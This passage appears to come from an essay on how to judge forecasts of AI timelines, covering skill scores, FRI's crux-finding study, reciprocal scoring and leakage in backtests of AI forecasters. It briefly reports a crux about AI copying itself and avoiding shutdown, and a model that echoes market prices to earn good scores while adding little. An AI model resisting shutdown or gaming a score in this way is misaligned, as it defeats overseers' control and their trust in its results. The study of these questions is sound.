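Crox's rerun of Davidson's model could not test the model's structure this way, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Moravec's simpler rule, that AI follows once AI researchers can afford a computer as powerful as the brain, is easier to test. With his 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power and the measured price of graphics chips, the rule gives a date of about 2014. It fails badly, because AI was only getting good at labelling photographs then. With his 1998 estimate, the rule gives about 2022 and looks much better.

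A judge can make almost any model look good or bad by choosing which inputs to correct. A fair judge corrects only inputs that someone has measured. In forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, the most important input is usually the compute it needs, which nobody has measured.

The 2026 reply to Alexander about Cotra's report explains why one badly wrong input matters so much. If someone multiplies five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five. But if one guess is off by a factor of a thousand, the answer will be off by roughly as much, however careful the other four were.

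### Comparing with a simple extrapolation

A forecaster's accuracy means little unless the judge knows how well a simple rule would have done. A skill score compares the two. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to the rule's error, so a perfect forecaster scores 1, a forecaster who matches the rule scores 0, and a forecaster who does worse than the rule scores below 0.

In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the programming test SWE-Bench Verified missed by 7.1 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 25.9, so the median's skill score was 0.73. But a forecast of no change is easy to beat when several companies are competing to raise scores on the test. A forecast that extends the recent trend is harder to beat, and the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to do so.

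The same comparison also works for individual parts of a forecast. Cotra lowered the best available estimate of algorithmic progress from 1.7-fold a year to about 1.3-fold, and Epoch AI later measured 3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits growth rates, her skill score for this part is about −0.5, meaning that the original estimate was closer than hers.

The simplest strategy for a forecaster who can see other people's forecasts is to copy them. *The copier line*, an analysis of more than 400,000 AI forecasts on prediction-market questions, discusses a model whose answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A model that reads the price and adjusts it slightly would produce a correlation like that. It could get an excellent Brier score while adding almost no information to the market price, and so could a person who looks up the market before answering.

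The weakness of this method is that a critic can choose the rule after the results come in. For example, the experts' spring 2026 forecast of AI task lengths matched the long-run trend but fell far short of the faster trend since 2024, so a critic's verdict would depend on which trend they chose. A judge can avoid this by fixing the rule beforehand or by reporting the score against both trends.

### Saying in advance what would change your mind

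Forecasters can also commit in advance to how they will react to events. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 25% chance to a particular warning sign by 2030. She says she would raise her catastrophe forecast to 38% if the sign appeared and lower it to 14% if it didn't. Her numbers are consistent, because 0.25 × 38% + 0.75 × 14% = 20%. If the sign hasn't appeared by 2030 and she still says 20%, a judge can see that she isn't following her own reasoning, seventy years before anyone can score her main forecast.

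The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such signs in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

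One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. Years of progress without one would somewhat reassure the worried group. The institute expects the answer to one of its top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them.

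The institute gives a good reason for this, which is that if a single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. These two groups also disagreed mostly about later events. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. A forecaster could therefore be right about everything up to 2030 without settling most of the disagreement.

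The institute is exploring a measure that may draw more information from each crux. The woman in the example expects her forecast to stay at 20% on average. A sceptic who gives the warning sign a 5% chance should expect her forecast to fall to 15.2% on average. The 4.8-point difference is how far her forecast would be expected to fall if the sceptic understands the next few years better than she does.

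The cruxes also overlap. If AI can copy itself, it can probably do several other things on the list, and the institute didn't ask how people would react to combinations of answers. In its companion project on conditional trees, AI experts build a branching set of questions in which each probability depends on the earlier answers. A tree accounts for the overlap, but ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, so someone has to choose which branches to ask about.

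People can easily misread a conditional forecast as a claim about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster might predict more deaths with a mandate, even if she is sure masks save lives, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. Forecaster A's 90% has the same ambiguity. It may mean that compute produces the milestone, or that investors will keep paying for compute only if AI is going well. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if someone imposed the change immediately and nothing else changed.

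Sometimes a forecaster can honestly give only conditional statements. In the 2026 discussion of Cotra's report, a commenter recalls being asked in 2015 to estimate the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars. Different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The commenter published no estimate, explained why, and drew a flowchart of possible developments with advice for each. The flowchart was probably more useful to the client than a number, but nobody can score it because it gave no probabilities.

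### Predicting other forecasters

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for questions that won't resolve in time. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Predictions with smaller squared errors earn larger prizes. Each forecaster expects the others to research the question and give sensible answers, so her best strategy should be to work out the truth.

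An experiment tested this by giving ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases to 1,284 people, assigned at random to three groups. In one group, the most accurate people were promised prizes (ordinary scoring). In another, the prizes were for the people whose answers came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). The third group had no incentive to be accurate. The median person scored 0.53 standard deviations better than the third group's average under ordinary scoring, 0.52 under reciprocal scoring and 0.34 in the third group itself. On a second measure, which also covered the ranges that people gave, ordinary scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

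That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people put in effort. It is weaker evidence about long-range forecasts, because all ten questions resolved within four weeks and the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for accuracy prizes. The other participants were scored against a panel that would soon be scored against real outcomes. A panel forecasting events in 2100 would have no such check on its accuracy.

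In a second study, agreement between forecasting teams was a poor guide to their accuracy. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Without talking to each other, the teams ranked 13 policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, when just under 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 in all of 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by late September. Some of their policy rankings agree with later research, but they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order first among single policies, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

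Forecasters can also game the system, since everyone wins if everyone answers zero. Karger and colleagues show that this fails as long as people know that at least one participant will do the work properly. A forecaster with private evidence also has a reason to leave it out, because the other team won't have it. Karger and colleagues propose using big teams to address this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This works for an obscure article, but not for an unreleased AI model that only one company's staff have seen.

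Reciprocal scoring, like scoring people by their closeness to the consensus, fails when the whole group is wrong. Someone who in 2022 privately gave AI a 30% chance of Olympiad gold, and knew that superforecasters would say about 2%, would have earned the best reciprocal score by answering 2%. That answer would have hidden her own estimate, which was the most useful information she had.

It helps to ask forecasters for both their own view and an estimate of what others will say. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a method called Bayesian truth serum that does this. One way to combine the answers favours whichever view is more common than people expected. If 30% of forecasters say that AI will win gold, but on average they expect only 10% to say so, the method picks gold over the majority's view. The idea is that people who know something unusual also know that it is unusual. But no way of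 combining answers will reveal the reason for fast progress if nobody in the group has seen it.

Accurately predicting other forecasters' views is also not a sure sign of good judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants in the 2022 tournament who were best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The first group may have had better judgement. But people often assume that others think as they do, and those who already share a group's typical view will then predict the group well.

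One commenter on the adversarial collaboration says that if an argument doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, that is an extremely strong signal that it isn't good enough. It is some evidence, but weaker when those people have a poor record on the subject, as superforecasters did on AI up to 2025. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) more cautiously proposes supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with scores based on other people's judgments, including scores for predicting which explanations others will find insightful.

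### Sending an AI forecaster back in time

An AI forecaster can come close to forgetting the last six years and trying again, which a human forecaster such as Cotra cannot do. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that companies that build AI forecasters wipe the systems' memory, give them a snapshot of old data and rerun them on past questions as often as they like. A researcher could run an AI forecaster on the evidence of 2020 with and without a particular study, and see how much that study changes its timeline.

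These reruns, known as backtests, show how much the system's answers vary by chance. But even a thousand runs can only be compared with the one history that happened.

Tests of an AI system's forecasting are worthless if the system already knows the answers. An AI model learns from text up to some cutoff date, and that text may describe the outcome the model is supposed to predict. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to ignore later events fails because it can't reliably tell which of its knowledge is too recent. The paper instead proposes breaking the model's reasoning into single claims, dating each one, and using only those that a check confirms were available at the time.

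Even a little leaked knowledge of the outcome distorts a model's score. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) calculate this effect for a model that mixes the true outcome with the forecast it would make without the leak. Suppose that forecast is 30% for an event that happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.49 (lower is better). If the leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score drops to 0.12, which is three quarters of the improvement that full knowledge would bring. The effect is largest on questions whose outcomes surprised people.

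The usual check for memorised answers is whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie applied the same kind of comparison to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still failed the check. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the period near its cutoff, and this produces the same pattern as memorisation. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of data from the backtest alone can distinguish the two causes.

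Outside information can help show whether a model predicted an outcome or remembered it. A sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff suggests a leak, because memorised answers stop at that date, while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually after it. A judge can also compare the model with a similar one that could not have seen any of the answers. When Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in test models, these methods detected them and found none in a clean copy. In five real models that looked suspicious on the usual check, the methods found no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested, though they could have missed a small leak.

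Some knowledge of the outcome leaks into a test through the choice of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Reporters then write less about it, so someone who later builds questions from news reports will probably leave it out, even though forecasters would have asked about its future beforehand. Restricting a search to old pages doesn't fully prevent leaks. One such search returned an explanation of the Electoral College that was relevant only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The problem is serious for AI because someone who writes questions today for a test set in 2020 will naturally ask about language models, and a forecaster could infer from that choice which technology succeeded.

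### Process or outcome?

A commenter who sides with Yudkowsky, responding to the 2026 reply to Alexander, rejects giving credit for anything that merely looks like good reasoning. The commenter argues that any bureaucracy can pay for a 169-page report full of equations and graphs, and will tend to get one whose conclusion doesn't shock it. The comment retells an old story about a retired engineer who fixes a machine by making one chalk mark, then charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. In this analogy, commissioning the report corresponds to the $5 mark. The commenter warns that people who prize something other than accuracy will get that instead.

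In studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, forecasters who wrote longer explanations tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.12 in one study and 0.22 in another, so length accounted for at most 5% of the variation in accuracy. The correlations were slightly higher for mentioning comparable past cases, at 0.18 and 0.32. With correlations this weak, a judge who looks for signs of careful thought in explanations will often pick the less accurate forecaster.

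But the commenter's own standard, "stepwise validity and final accuracy", covers the process as well as the outcome, so the complaint is about judging reasoning by its appearance. Scoring the parts and rerunning the model are attempts to check the steps themselves. The commenter also says that the $495 kind of knowledge is mostly tacit and nearly impossible to write down. If so, outsiders can recognise it only from a long record of correct forecasts, which nobody has for the arrival of human-level AI.

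In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, including Tetlock, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. The accuracy group forecast better than the reasoning group, and the gap grew over time, although earlier research had mostly warned that a focus on outcomes makes judgement worse. The reasoning group was better at sharing knowledge, and its explanations made the people who read them more accurate. The group accountable for both forecast better than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

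These results favour judging by outcomes when questions are frequent and feedback is quick, as in that tournament. A company choosing someone to forecast next year's test scores should look at the person's past accuracy and needn't care how they achieved it. The tournament is weaker evidence on how to judge timelines, because people predicting human-level AI can't learn from many results as its forecasters could.

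For a single distant event, judging the forecaster's reasoning is more useful than judging the outcome, if the forecaster has made testable claims. It also helps readers who want to learn from a forecast as well as decide whom to believe. Other forecasters could correct Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress and keep the rest of her model, but Yudkowsky's early date gave them little to reuse, even if it proves much closer to the actual date.
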